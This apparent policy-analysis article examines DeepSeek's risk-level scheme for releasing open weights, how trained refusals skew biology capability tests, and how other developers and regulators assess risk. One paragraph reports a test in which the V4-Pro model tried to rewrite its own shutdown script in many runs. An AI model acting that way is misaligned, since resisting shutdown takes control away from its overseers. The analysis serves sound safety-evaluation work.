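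Other developers have already addressed the problem of refusals hiding what a model can do. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss before measuring its biological capabilities, and the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI calls for measuring the most capability a well-resourced user could extract. DeepSeek could do the same by adding one sentence to its policy.

The press accounts also differ on which models must be tested without service-layer guardrails. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, and Guancha say that every model intended for open release must be, while Cheng lists the test among the conditions for L2. If Cheng's narrower reading is right, DeepSeek could publish an L1 model after testing it only with the guardrails on.

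Filters can greatly change the results of such tests. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The test measured loss of control, not biological risk, but a developer that tested only the hosted version would have underestimated how often the downloaded version did this by a factor of more than three.

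### How refusals could put a model in the wrong level

Trained refusals could also distort the comparison that decides a model's level, because most capability tests mark a refusal as a wrong answer. For example, a new model might be able to get 60% of a biology test right but score 48% because it refuses a fifth of the questions, spread evenly across those it would get right and wrong. If the strongest open-weight model refuses nothing and scores 50%, the new model would look like L1 and avoid the red-line analysis, although it would be clearly ahead without its refusals.

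Refusals by the closed models cause the opposite mistake. A closed model that would get 70% of questions right but refuses three in ten scores 49%, so a fairly ordinary open-weight model with 52% would count as L3. That mistake is safer for the public, but it could needlessly keep a useful model from being released. DeepSeek would need to report refusals separately for every model in the comparison, or use questions that none of them has much reason to refuse.

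A model's level can also depend on which test is used. On the virology troubleshooting test (VCT), GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. If those two were the reference models, a new model scoring 55% would be both L1, because it is weaker than the best open-weight model, and L3, because it is stronger than the closed one. The levels make sense only if closed models are ahead, and on this test they may not be. On the test of rare specialist knowledge (WCB), GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points ahead of Kimi K3, which leaves plenty of room for a middle level. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so its staff have to settle such cases.

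A model's level also depends on what competitors have released. A model that is L2 in December could be L1 by March without any change to its weights, because a rival has published something stronger. This makes sense if DeepSeek cares about marginal risk, since people who want a dangerous model will use the stronger one. But it also means that the most capable model to pass as L1 gets more capable every few months. DeepSeek seems aware of this problem, since according to Cheng its risk estimates record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. It is unclear how much weight the cumulative figure gets in a decision, and the L1 route requires no red-line analysis.

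At L2, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release. If it takes this seriously, it should favour data filtering over trained refusals. DeepSeek says it strictly cleans and filters its training text, but Cheng doesn't say whether the filters cover biology, and outsiders would find it hard to check. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which covers the company's disclosures up to December 2025, gave DeepSeek zero for explaining how it acquires its data. The company had mentioned sources such as public web pages, e-books and licensed collections, but without much detail.

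DeepSeek also counts licence terms that prohibit harmful uses among its protections for open weights. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack. Besides, DeepSeek mostly publishes its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use, so it would have to add such terms separately.

### How other developers decide

Reflection AI's Open Safety Framework also compares a model with other open-weight models, and the company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" on that basis. Under DeepSeek's rules, Beam would be at least L2 if the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test alone determined its level, because it came first among 13 open-weight models, by less than a point. It came eighth on the test of routine laboratory biology, which would make it L1. DeepSeek's scheme would therefore require more scrutiny of Beam if testers used its highest result, and no more than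 usual if they used an average.

Reflection AI watched people use the model, which DeepSeek's policy doesn't clearly require. The trial had only 20 participants and no comparison group working without a model. Still, a developer has to run some trial of this kind to find out whether capability turns into uplift.

Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A short delay can help in cybersecurity because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the model. It would help much less in biology, because two weeks isn't long enough to develop a vaccine or change how laboratories and suppliers screen their customers, and the weights are just as capable when they are released.

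Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open releases safer, according to Guancha. These plans also focus on capability, but they don't cover biology. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had at most three sentences on safety and data. Moonshot focused on refusals instead, citing a "high refusal rate" in its own tests when it responded to the BBC's findings about Kimi. That rate is relevant for ordinary users of Kimi, but not for people who alter the weights.

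### What Chinese developers disclose

Until recently, outsiders had little information about pre-release testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, none of them Chinese. That month, DeepSeek released V3.2, which it said was only slightly behind the top American models. The newsletter Transformer wrote in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the company didn't appear to have tested the model's safety before release.

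A company that publishes no test results may still have tested its model. In September 2025 the newspaper DigiTimes reported an explanation from Sarah Sun, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore. Sun argued that American companies publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money, while Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors in China are less likely to accept a model that looks risky. If that's right, how much a company publishes depends partly on its investors and regulators, so the length of developers' safety reports is not a sound basis for ranking their caution.

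DeepSeek's policy would require every model card to confirm that DeepSeek had evaluated the model, name the risks it had covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for release. Readers would learn much more from this than from a refusal rate. But ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, so the most important evidence about an L3 model could remain unpublished.

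### What governments measure

CAISI, a US government body, examines the biological risk of open-weight models, but it tested GLM-5.2's capability and readiness to answer biology questions only after Z.AI had published the weights. CAISI can use its findings to warn hospitals, companies and other governments about a model, but it can't recall the weights.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. The developers choose the tests, so a company could comply while measuring a model's capability without first removing its refusals, provided it described its method honestly.

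Chinese rules have emphasized refusals more. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued security requirements for AI services offered to the public in China. A provider is supposed to check that its service refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit sensibly prevents a provider from passing by refusing everything. But the questions to be refused mainly concern banned political and social content and discrimination, so a service could meet both limits and still answer every dangerous question about virology. The requirements also apply to services, so a provider can meet them by using a filter that isn't included when somebody downloads the weights.

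### Reading a new headline

Suppose a newspaper, citing a CAISI test, reports that GLM-5.2 is worse than American models at blocking questions about biological weapons. Readers can ask five questions to judge how much they can conclude from the test.

| Question | CAISI's biology test | What the answer permits |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers use a file or a hosted service? | GLM-5.2 as a file without filters; the American models as services with filters | A plain copy of GLM-5.2 gives more help than an American account. It may or may not have weaker refusal training. |
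| Did they measure refusals or capability? | How often and in how much detail the model answered | GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer. It needn't know more biology. |
| Did they check accuracy? | No | Some detailed answers may be wrong. |
| Did they remove the refusals? | No | The result describes unmodified copies. Altered copies may answer more. |
| What was the baseline? | Other Chinese open-weight models and closed American ones | The test doesn't measure uplift over web search or compare GLM-5.2 with American open-weight models. |

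The headline is accurate if it means that an unmodified GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than the American services do. This test alone does not show that GLM-5.2 is the most dangerous of the models.

Other evidence can fill some of the gaps left by refusal rates. GLM-5.2 scored more than twice the human experts' average on the VCT, which shows that it is good at virology troubleshooting, so many of its answers are probably useful. That makes its willingness to answer more worrying than DeepSeek R1's was in early 2025. But people could already download DeepSeek-V3.1, which answers nearly everything. GLM-5.2 gave better answers to people looking for a model that doesn't refuse, and stronger refusals wouldn't have kept those answers from anyone with an altered copy.

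The same questions apply to favorable results. Reflection AI says at the front of its Beam report that the model refused or "pivoted" in response to 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Giving both figures is better practice than is usual in headlines. If every harmless request that Beam didn't comply with counts as a refusal, its Youden's J is 0.889 − 0.185, or about 0.70, which is respectable.

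But the 88.9% is an average over many categories of harm and over the turns of a conversation. On BioTIER's dangerous biology prompts, Beam refused 64.6%. The 88.9% also includes pivots, where the model presumably steers towards something safer, and another tester might score some of those as partial help. Reflection AI says the rate is the highest among open-weight models "on the Pareto frontier", meaning models that no rival beats on every measure compared. Without knowing which measures the company chose, and which models that excluded, a reader can't tell whether Beam refuses more than every other open-weight model.

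A company that wants to offer Beam to its customers unmodified could reasonably start from the 88.9% and then test the kinds of request it expects. A government worried about what a trained biologist could do with an altered copy should start from Beam's biology scores, which are close to those of other open-weight models. It should then ask Reflection AI how much those scores rise after someone removes the refusals and trains the model further in biology.
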